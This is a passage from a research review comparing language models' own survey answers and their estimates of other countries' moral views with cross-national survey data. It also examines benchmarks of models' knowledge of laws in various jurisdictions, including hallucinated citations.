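The newest comparison uses the European Social Survey, partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's results in their training text. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 and several from the French company Mistral. They took 47 questions that interviewers had put to 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and used its most frequent answer. For each person and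 question they calculated

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

and averaged the scores over the questions that all ten models answered.

The models' answers matched those of Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with average scores 0.09 apart, or about one point on a question with answers from 0 to 10. People in Scandinavia and central Europe generally scored high, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries scored low. DeepSeek's models followed much the same pattern as the others. Nobody in China took part in the survey, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek's models also lean towards Chinese views.

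Scores also differed within countries. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and people with more education or more comfortable incomes scored higher too. To check whether countries such as Sweden and Bulgaria differ only because different kinds of people live there, the researchers reweighted every country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on. The gaps between countries hardly shrank. But a person's country accounted for only 7 to 28 percent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, so calling a model's values "Swedish" would hide how much Swedes differ from one another.

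A model's overall score is also a poor measure of how well it represents Europeans. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.745, and GPT-5.5 was among the lowest, at 0.581, but Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75 and one that always answered 10 would score 0.55, regardless of the questions. The gaps between groups of people are more informative, and the researchers found that differences in how readily people give extreme answers do not explain most of these gaps.

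Refusals also affect the comparison. Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the time and DeepSeek V4 about 1 percent. The researchers had to leave out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions.

### When labels and order change the answer

These comparisons assume that a model would give much the same answer if the question were presented slightly differently. Kazuhiro Takemoto asked several models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses who should die, and concluded that many of the models' preferences matched people's. Oh and Demberg (2025) later tested the assumption on Moral Machine dilemmas in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*.

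Oh and Demberg found a flaw in Takemoto's scenarios. In three quarters of the scenarios that compared group sizes, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group, so a model that always picked Case 1 regardless of content would have appeared to favor saving more lives.

They corrected this and then changed details that should not matter. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2, a small model from 2023, changed 53 percent of its answers, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B changed 20 percent. When they instead swapped the original labels between the two outcomes, Llama 3.1 70B changed 37 percent. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 13 percent of the dilemmas.

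Requiring sixteen identical answers is a strict test. A model that had an 87 percent chance of keeping its original answer in each of the other 15 versions would pass only about 12 percent of the time, if the chances were independent. Comparing topics is more useful. Oh and Demberg also counted how often a model's answers to three versions of a dilemma were not all the same. Random guessing would produce this result 75 percent of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 16 percent for choices between people and pets, and 70 percent for choices between men and women. The model had a fairly steady preference for saving people over pets, but was close to guessing between men and women.

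All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), a follow-up study, covers 52 models, up to OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5. Larger open models came closer to people's choices, but newer versions of a model were not always closer than older ones. The study kept the original "Case 1" and "Case 2" prompts, so some of the differences it found between versions may come from the labels.

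Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made the same criticism of international surveys. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. Across the 15 countries in their data, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

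Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. When they made GPT-4o choose between countries, it again favoured some of the 11 they tested, but it chose a neutral option every time they offered one. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a ranking of nations, although a model that picks the neutral option may still have that preference.

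The same team had less success than Tao and colleagues with naming a country in the prompt. Even with the better of two prompts, the models' answers were on average 1.9 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The two results are compatible, because a prompt can bring a model closer to Nigerian opinion, for example, and still leave it further from Nigerian opinion than Brazilian opinion is.

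### How much of the skew survives

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the cultural map test with twelve models and measured how unstable the answers were. Most of the models were small or old, but they included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, from China, three versions of Qwen2.5 and Yi-6B. The researchers wrote 30 versions of the instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question they calculated

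noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent). Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its standard answer under 25 of the 29 other wordings, though its answers typically varied by only about a point on the ten-point scale.

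Even so, every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half, including the four Chinese ones. Two models couldn't be placed because Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. This shared lean is consistent with the high ratios, because the ratio divides by the differences between models, which are small if all the models lean the same way. A high ratio therefore means that the test can't reliably tell one model from another, but a lean they all share can still be real.

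Asking in another language does not remove the lean. In the comparison of Chinese and American models, Haslett and colleagues found that matching the language of the World Values Survey questions to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by only about 0.04. Telling the model it was Chinese or American had about the same effect.

Wedgwood and colleagues tested more languages and newer models. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian. They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's answers and those of people interviewed in the same language. With English prompts, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.36. Prompting in the people's own language changed many answers, but it reduced the distance only for Gemini, by 0.012, and increased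 it for the other three models by up to 0.034.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise finds that models' moral judgments vary with the language of the prompt but do not simply reproduce the values of that language's speakers. When the researchers prompted the models in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, none of the moral foundations they measured predicted the models' decisions, although psychologists have linked several Asian and Arab cultures with a strong concern for authority, loyalty and purity.

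Despite the criticism, the evidence therefore still supports a broad lean towards the values of Western and democratic countries. Researchers have found it in models from American, European and Chinese companies, with different surveys and in several languages. The evidence is too weak to establish a model's exact position on a map or small differences between models, such as whether one is slightly more Western than another. Nearly all of it also comes from short survey questions with fixed options, and few people talk to a chatbot that way.

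### Holding a view and reporting one

A model whose own answers are secular and Western could still report correctly what other societies believe. Comparing its own answers with survey results cannot show whether it does, because the model is asked only for its own views.

Wedgwood and colleagues used the same survey questions to test prompts that changed only the language and prompts that mentioned a country in one of three ways. The country prompts said that the user was from there, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. The last asks the model to estimate other people's answers. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to people's actual answers, compared with its own answers in English. Negative numbers mean that the answers moved further away.

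| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models came closest to people's answers when asked for an estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking for an estimate worked no better than role-play. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. It could not have fallen to zero, because the researchers compared a single answer with the whole range of answers in a country.

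The improvement was largest in places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest in Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models' errors were smaller to begin with. The improvement also depended on the subject. When estimating, GPT-5.4 put countries in roughly the right order on religion, with the Arab countries well above the world average and Britain, Canada and China well below it. It did badly on trust in institutions, greatly overestimating trust in India and missing the high level in China.

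So a model's own answers are a poor guide to what it will report about other people, at least on religion. Skewed answers are still a reason to doubt its reports, because the model learns to produce both from much the same text. If little of that text comes from Bulgaria, the model's own answers may differ from Bulgarians' answers, and its reports of their views may be inaccurate. The model may also attribute its own answers to others, a possibility that the next section examines. But a model with no skew could misreport societies too. For example, its own answers could match the world average on every question while it wrongly reports that every country holds the average view.

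## Tests of models that estimate what other populations believe

A claim about what most societies believe depends on estimates for many societies, most of which appear rarely in a model's training text. Several research teams have tested such estimates by asking a model how people in a given population would answer a survey question, then comparing its estimate with the answers those people gave.

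### Forty-eight countries and six moral values

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate the moral values of the average person in each of 48 countries. They compared the estimates with 90,802 people's answers to a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rated statements about six values from 1 to 5. The values are care, equality, proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Equality and proportionality replace fairness, which was a single value in the earlier questionnaire.

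According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the team gave several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the same statements and scale, and repeated each question ten times, producing 103,680 answers. Repeating a question reduces random variation but adds no countries, so the comparison for each model uses 288 averages, one for each of six values in each of 48 countries.

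The team measured the overall error for a country as a distance:

d = √ Σ (estimate − survey average)², summed over the six values

If a model is half a point too low on every value, d is √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22. Because d would be the same if the model were half a point too high, the team also looked at the direction of the errors.

The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral values overall, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that they tended to overestimate concern for care and authority in Western nations. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most nations, especially less Westernized ones. The estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. A user who asked one of these models whether most societies care about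 purity could therefore have been told that fewer do than actually do.

Two further tests make it unlikely that English wording or one questionnaire explains the result. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers found the same pattern when they used the theory of morality as seven kinds of cooperation, which Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse had tested on ethnographic records, with data from 63 countries in 29 languages. They also ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

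The main human sample came from the internet, though, so it probably includes too many educated and well-connected people. The team weighted the answers by age and sex, but this can't correct for who is online. If Nigerians who fill in online questionnaires care less about purity than other Nigerians do, the models' real error on purity is larger than the study found.

Another possible problem is that people in some countries choose high numbers on almost any rating scale. In questionnaires like this one, agreeing with a statement generally indicates moral concern, so a country with that habit will look more concerned about everything. A model that ignored the habit would underestimate the country's scores even if it were right about the country's morals. Using a questionnaire based on another theory doesn't rule this out if people again answer on rating scales. The habit could explain part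 of the gap between regions, but it doesn't explain well why the models overestimated some values and underestimated others.

Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, thinks the errors probably come from the training text and from the later stage in which developers make chatbots more acceptable to users. He also noted that models may estimate values more accurately in countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. That pattern would be consistent with training text as a source of the errors, but countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more Western, so press freedom may not be the cause.

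In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. Her results support this advice for the models she tested. But newer models have replaced all the OpenAI models named above, and when Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for an estimate, it improved most in places such as Jordan and Egypt. Zewail's study shows which errors to look for in current models, but not how large those errors are.

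### Why a correlation of 0.90 can mislead

Other researchers report much better results. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, tested how well 20 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, could estimate the acceptability of the World Values Survey's 19 kinds of conduct in 55 countries. Their prompt told the model to recall a country's norms about the conduct, reason about whether people there find it acceptable, and then give a score from −1 to 1. The correlation between the model's scores and the survey was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3 in Ramezani and Xu's earlier work.

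But the researchers calculated each correlation over all 1,045 combinations of country and topic at once. People almost everywhere judge theft more harshly than divorce, and a model gets credit for knowing this even if it can't tell Sweden from Egypt. Let B be the variance between the topics' world averages, and W the average variance between countries within a topic. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) A model that gave every country the world average on each topic would have a correlation of

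r = √( B / (B + W) )

If B and W are equal, this is 0.71, even though the model knows nothing about any particular country.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.82 with people's when Wang pooled all the questions and countries, but the median correlation was only 0.44 when Wang compared the 30 countries on one question at a time. The second figure matters more to someone who wants to know which countries accept a particular practice.

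Even the pooled figures in *EvalMORAAL* differ by region, averaging 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. Most countries are outside the West, so a claim about most countries depends mainly on the less accurate estimates.

*EvalMORAAL* also used the older method of comparing the probabilities of phrases such as "morally good" and "morally bad". Asking for a score gave a higher correlation for every model, by about 0.10 on average on the World Values Survey. The older method can also be unstable. In an earlier paper, Mohammadi and colleagues used it on Llama 3.3 70B and found a correlation of 0.04 with the World Values Survey. In *EvalMORAAL*, it gave 0.66 for the same model, although three of the five pairs of phrases were the same. This difference is a reason to distrust results from the older method, whether high or low.

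The team also had the models check each other's reasoning, without showing them which country or topic it was about. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest correlation with the World Values Survey of all 20 models, at 0.67, yet the other models accepted 76 percent of its explanations as valid. The coherence of a chatbot's account of another culture is therefore weak evidence that the account is true.

### How small differences between countries create a consensus

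A model can also report the average view across countries fairly well but understate how much the countries differ. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, tested five small models for this, including two versions of GPT-2 and a small version of BLOOM. They put the models' scores and the World Values Survey's national averages on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

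The survey's average over all countries and topics was −0.58, well on the disapproving side. The models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47, so all five rated the behaviour as more acceptable than people had. The models also made countries look more alike. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. On homosexuality, one of the topics on which countries differ most, the survey average was −0.40 and the variance 0.209. BLOOM's average was 0.87 and its variance 0.002, which would mean that people in every country strongly approve of homosexuality.

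A made-up example shows how shrinking the differences between countries can, by itself, make a consensus appear. Suppose people in ten countries rate some behaviour from 1 to 10, and a country counts as accepting it if its average rating is above 5.5, the middle of the scale. The first row of the table gives the true averages. The other two rows give a model's estimates, which have the correct overall average of 6 but put each country closer to it.

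| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Distances shrunk to 22% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 8 of 10 |
| Distances shrunk to 10% | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 10 of 10 |

The model puts the countries in exactly the right order, and its correlation with the truth is 1, but it turns a narrow majority into a unanimous one. If the overall average were 5, the same shrinking of differences between countries would create a consensus against the behaviour. Both percentages come from real tests. BLOOM's scores on homosexuality varied about a tenth as much as the survey's (√(0.002 / 0.209) ≈ 0.10). Wang found the 22 percent figure for a somewhat newer model that was given only the name of each respondent's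 country.

The finding about small models deserves somewhat less weight. Mohammadi and colleagues took the scores from word probabilities, and a model may give "right" a higher probability than "wrong" simply because "right" is the more common word. That would raise every country's score on every topic. In other work, the group rescaled scores so that a model's lowest became −1 and its highest 1. If they did the same here, one extreme score could squeeze the others together and make the countries look more alike than the model rated them. All five models were also tiny, even by the standards of the time when the paper appeared.

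In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) tested newer models with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 19 cultural contexts and also concluded that the models fail to represent the variety of moral views.

Models do not make countries look more alike on every subject, however. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's answers in several languages with survey data. On breaches of civic duty, the model was strict everywhere and its answers barely differed between countries. On political violence, its answers varied more than people's did. A model like this would overstate agreement on some subjects and hide it on others, so no single correction would fix all of its consensus claims. (The test changed the language of the question, so it is weaker evidence about estimates than a test that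 asks the model to describe a population.)

### When a model agrees with what it says most people think

A model might also produce its estimates by attributing its own answers to other people. Psychologists call this projection and have often found that people overestimate how many others share their opinions.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) collected relevant data in a study of common sense, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 short statements and, in a separate chat, whether they thought most other people would. The statements ranged from plain facts to political opinions and aphorisms. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude 3, but most were open models that developers have since replaced. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,046 people,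 who each answered the same two questions about 50 of the statements.

On average, a model gave the same answer to both questions about 90 percent of the time. A model that agrees with the majority and correctly identifies the majority view will give matching answers, so this rate is not suspicious in itself. The important measure is how often a model gives matching answers that are both wrong.

The published averages allow a rough calculation. The researchers gave each model one score for how often its own answer matched the majority's and another for how often it correctly predicted the majority. They combined the two by taking the square root of their product. The combined score averaged 72 percent, and for most models the two scores were about equal. If both were 72 percent and the two answers matched 90 percent of the time, the statements would divide like this:

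| | Estimate of the majority is right | Estimate of the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer matches the majority's | 67% | 5% |
| Own answer differs from the majority's | 5% | 23% |

When such a model misjudged the majority's answer, its own answer also differed from the majority's in 23 of 28 cases (82 percent). If the two kinds of error were unrelated, this would happen in only 28 percent of cases, and the model's own answer would match its estimate of the majority's on about 60 percent of statements instead of 90 percent.

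Projection would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit too. A model may have misread a statement and made the same mistake in both chats. The influence could also run the other way, if the model's own answer repeats what it learned most people say. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the small samples. Only about 23 people rated each statement, and if 57 percent of the population agrees with a statement, a sample of 23 will show a majority against it about one time in four. A model that correctly answered "yes" to both questions would then be marked wrong twice.

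In some cases, the models clearly did not project their own answers onto other people. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. GPT-3.5 agreed with a probability of 95 percent that experience is imperative to run a country, but gave only a 40 percent probability that most others would agree, when in fact 19 of 22 people did. To show that projection causes the errors, researchers would have to change a model's own opinion, for example by further training, and see whether its estimates of other people's opinions also changed.

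The study also based its measure of what "most people" think on a narrow group, English-speaking residents of the United States who did paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. About 80 percent were white, 62 percent had at least a four-year college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. The question did not specify which population "most people" referred to, so a model that correctly estimated what most of the world thinks would still have lost points wherever these respondents thought differently.

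The study also found that many models are bad at judging the size of a majority. The researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as its estimate of the share of people who would agree. Models such as Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus often gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a statement that 57 percent of people accept could look the same as one that nearly everybody accepts. This can make a divided population look united, and understating the differences between countries can do the same for the world as a whole.

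### What a country's name adds

Wang's study of the European Social Survey shows which part of a prompt a model uses to estimate a country's opinions. Wang described 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries to two small models, asked them to answer 42 survey questions as each respondent, and averaged the answers by country. Researchers call this silicon sampling. The questions covered subjects such as trust, immigration, religion, health and the rights of gay men and lesbians. The models were Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The results below are for Qwen, which did better.

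When the prompt gave Qwen only the respondents' age and gender, its country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03 across the questions). Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, and the country's name alone also gave 0.52. A full profile of 20 facts, including education, income and political leaning, gave only 0.44.

Wang then swapped the countries' names, so that a Finn, for example, might be described as Portuguese, with the same age, job and income. This made the estimates for the respondents' real countries worse than when Qwen was given no country name, so Qwen was using the name. Within a country, however, its answers barely correlated with those of the individuals it was imitating.

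Wang concludes that the model applies a general assumption about each country and does not revise it when it learns more about the respondent. The assumption might come from survey results in the training text or from national stereotypes, and the experiment does not show which. People have the same difficulty. Wang cites a 2005 study of 49 cultures in which people agreed about the character of different nations, but their descriptions did not match the personalities psychologists had measured there.

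On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The worst case, with a correlation of −0.82, was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The cause was the scale, not a mistaken picture of European attitudes. On this question, 1 means strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement, but the prompt gave the model only the numbers, and Qwen apparently treated higher numbers as more acceptance. Ten of the 11 backward rankings came from questions whose scales ran in this unexpected direction.

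Wang tested this explanation by labelling both ends of the scale in words. Adding the country's name had made the rankings worse on reversed-scale questions when the scale had only numbers. Once the ends were labelled, adding the name improved the rankings on eight of the ten reversed-scale questions in the main comparison, and the gap between reversed and ordinary questions disappeared. Someone chatting with a model in ordinary sentences is unlikely to run into this problem, but a researcher who leaves the scale unlabelled can badly underestimate what a model knows about different countries.

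Wang also compared the model with a simple baseline that estimates a country's answer to a question by averaging the survey results from the other countries in its region. The table shows the results, with the answers to every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Median correlation with real country averages | Median size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the full profile | 0.44 | 0.180 |
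| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and income per person | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a question with answers from 0 to 10, these errors correspond to 1.8 points for Qwen and about half a point for the other two methods. The average of neighbouring countries was closer to the true value than Qwen's estimate on 41 of the 42 questions. The neighbour average's lead in ranking countries was much less clear, since Qwen reached 0.52 when given only the country's name, and two identical runs typically differed by 0.06. Qwen's main weakness was estimating levels. Averaged over the questions, its answers were too high for all 30 countries, by 0.36 points for Finland and 1.40 for Bulgaria.

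Survey results from neighbouring countries predict a country's views well partly because neighbours share a history, which also makes their agreement poor independent evidence for a moral claim. The baseline had an advantage because it used real survey results from nearby countries and Qwen did not. Comparing the two is still the right test for anyone who has those results. But the baseline can't be used for a country whose neighbours no one has surveyed, and such countries are much more common outside Europe.

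Wang's results come from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two 2024 models small enough to run on a good home computer, so they don't show how well the best current models perform. Larger models have learned far more information about individual countries, and a later section covers whether they do better, especially when researchers give them national figures. The baseline is still worth keeping, because a model that can't beat the average of a country's neighbours adds nothing to existing surveys.

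### Ranking countries, estimating levels and counting

A model that reports what other populations believe may need to rank them, such as by knowing that Swedes accept divorce more readily than Egyptians do. It may also need to estimate levels, such as a country's average of about 4 on a ten-point scale. To claim a consensus, it needs to count, judging how many countries are past some threshold, such as having a majority in favour.

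A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. In the ten-country example, the model ranked the countries perfectly but counted all ten as accepting when only six were. A model could also misjudge the level of acceptance in every country and still count correctly, if every country were far enough from the threshold.

A modest error in a model's estimates can make a minority of countries look like a majority, as the World Values Survey's figures for divorce show. In the data that Mohammadi and colleagues used, the average across countries was −0.15 and the variance 0.125, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the national averages followed a bell curve, about 34 percent of countries would be above 0, on the accepting side. If a model's estimate for every country were 0.2 too high, which is 0.9 of a point on the survey's original ten-point scale, 56 percent would appear to accept divorce.

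The risk is much smaller for subjects on which countries agree. The variance between countries was only about 0.015 for stealing and for violence against people, and 0.018 for a man beating his wife. People in nearly all the surveyed countries strongly disapprove of these, so a model could be off by a full point on the ten-point scale and still be right that most societies condemn them. Claims about consensus are least reliable on subjects where many countries are close to the threshold, and those are usually the subjects people want to ask about.

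It also matters whether a model's errors lean in one direction. Errors in both directions partly cancel out, as in the earlier example of a researcher who misclassified one country in ten and still counted 116 countries instead of 120. But suppose people in 60 of 100 countries hold a certain view, and a model misses 12 of the 60 and wrongly adds none. It is right about 88 of the 100 countries, but it counts only 48 that hold the view, which is less than a majority. Zewail and colleagues found errors of this sort when models underestimated purity in most nations.

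None of these studies tested whether models can count how many countries hold a view. Zewail and colleagues measured levels, *EvalMORAAL* mostly rewarded knowledge of topics, and Wang measured ranking and levels. Nguyen and colleagues asked about majorities, but only within one unnamed population.

Researchers could easily use the Pew Research Center's 2013 survey of 39 countries to test whether a model counts consistently. They could ask it in how many of those countries a majority called gambling, for example, morally unacceptable, then ask about each country in a separate chat and count those where it says a majority did. If the two totals differed, the model's answer about the whole group could not have come from the same estimates it gives for each country.

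## Tests of what models know about the law of different countries

A claim that most legal systems have some rule rests on about 190 answers, one for each state, and each answer has to be right about the law and matched with the right country. Law is easier to test than opinion in one respect, because a researcher can look up the statute. Test results depend heavily on which country's law the test covers and whether it requires only the rule or also the exact provision behind it.

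### The same problems in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind the most popular chatbots in late 2024, on 100 everyday legal problems. The problems came from Reddit posts seeking legal advice on housing, work, family matters, and crime or traffic. In one, a tenant who had moved out 45 days earlier was still waiting for the deposit. Following comparative lawyers' functional method, the team removed details that identified a country, then asked each model about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

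The models had to answer the question, cite a provision and summarize it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They labelled a summary a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects, and a major one if it was worse.

| City | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

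These rates include some answers that stated the law correctly but cited the wrong provision. On the deposit question, one model correctly answered that a Californian landlord has 21 days, but it cited a neighbouring subsection, so the lawyers recorded a minor hallucination. Someone counting the places that set a deadline for returning deposits would still have got the right entry for California. The team also counted any answer that no written law applied as free of hallucination, and Gemini answered this way about a quarter of the time. Without such answers, the three rates rise to 50, 61 and 68 percent.

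The Sydney results show that a model's knowledge of one country's law can be uneven. The models hallucinated in 39 percent of cases when they cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, and in all 32 cases when they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. Part of this gap comes from the topic, since housing was the worst subject overall. But Sydney's hallucination rate was about the same as that of Los Angeles on employment (41 against 43 percent) and much higher on housing (79 against 55 percent). The size of the state may help explain this difference, since California's housing law is also state law, but California has 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million.

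Curran and colleagues suspect that models learn less about a law when fewer people have written about it, though they could not inspect the training text. If they are right, a model's count of how many states have a given law would be unreliable, because close to half of the world's states have fewer people than New South Wales, and so probably fewer people writing about their laws.

The team asked every question ten times and graded only the most common response. The more often that response appeared among the ten, the less often it contained a hallucination, with a rank correlation of −0.89. A user can therefore ask a question several times in new chats and distrust an answer that keeps changing. However, the correlation overstates how well this method works, because it compares averages for groups of answers, not single answers. It was also weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60. The method also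 misses mistakes that a model has learned thoroughly, because the model will repeat them every time.

### Laws that few people have written about

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generated far more commentary than Saudi Arabia's much newer Personal Data Protection Law. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free-to-use models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) which article of each law governs a given matter. The models answered from memory and could always reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

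On direct questions, the models named the right article of the GDPR 94 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 7 to 40 percent for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference for either law. The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors, because they gave 91 percent of their wrong citations a confidence of at least 80 percent.

Some of the questions were traps with no correct article. Several asked which Saudi article grants a right that is in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law, such as the right to take one's data to another company. The models correctly answered that no article existed on 89 percent of the GDPR traps but only half of the Saudi ones. Alrajeh found that the models never copied the GDPR's article number in 15 chances to do so. When they were wrong, they gave an article number from the Saudi law instead. Either error would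 wrongly add Saudi Arabia to a count of countries that grant the right.

Other mistakes would affect a count of countries less. Saudi Arabia's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach is in regulations made under the law, but in six of nine responses to questions of this kind, the models placed such a deadline in the law itself. The difference would matter to a lawyer drafting a compliance document, but not to a researcher who only wants to know whether Saudi Arabia has a deadline.

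Because of daily limits on free use, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned responses, 55 of them from Gemini. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance. The test doesn't show how well the best models available to paying users, or models that can look up the law, would do.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on Taiwanese law in *TW-LegalBench*. They gave 13 models a set of 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official examinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 81 percent. It scored 89 percent on constitutional law, which has few provisions and seldom changes, and 78 percent on administrative law, which is spread over many obscure and often amended statutes. All 13 models got the same 290 questions wrong. Those questions covered 149 statutes, including the one that established the National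 Palace Museum.

In one of the 290 questions, a reasonable guess misses a local rule. A widower gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other son the same amount to open a shop. He dies leaving 3 million in cash. Asked how much the student inherits, eleven models answered 1.5 million, an even split of the cash. But Taiwan's Civil Code treats a gift to start a business as an advance on the inheritance, and doesn't treat a gift for study that way. The shop money is therefore added back to the estate, which comes to 4.5 million, and the student gets half, 2.25 million.

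The models did far worse at citing the law. Given the facts of a criminal case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 5.7 percent accurate at naming the provisions the court had applied. The best result, 9.9 percent, came from a small model trained further on Taiwanese text. Some of these errors may be near misses, because the scoring distinguished between paragraphs and subparagraphs of the same article. Taiwan is a rich democracy that publishes its laws and judgments online. For most poorer countries with little law online, there may be no comparable test.

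Benchmarks that cover several countries do not always test knowledge of their law. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) asks models to classify court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, for example by the type of court. The model is given the decision, and the text often contains the answer. A simple keyword search scored 96 percent on one Dutch task. When the researchers masked the words that revealed the answer, scores on that task fell by as much as 48 points. Their audit also showed that an earlier version had marked answers wrong because they contained accented letters. This understated accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 points, which would have made models look very poor at Czech law in a comparison between countries.

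### Attaching each conclusion to its country

A model can know the laws of several jurisdictions and still mix up which law belongs to which. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests for this with the law of China, California and Germany. The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. All the questions about a given situation use the same facts, worded to avoid suggesting any jurisdiction.

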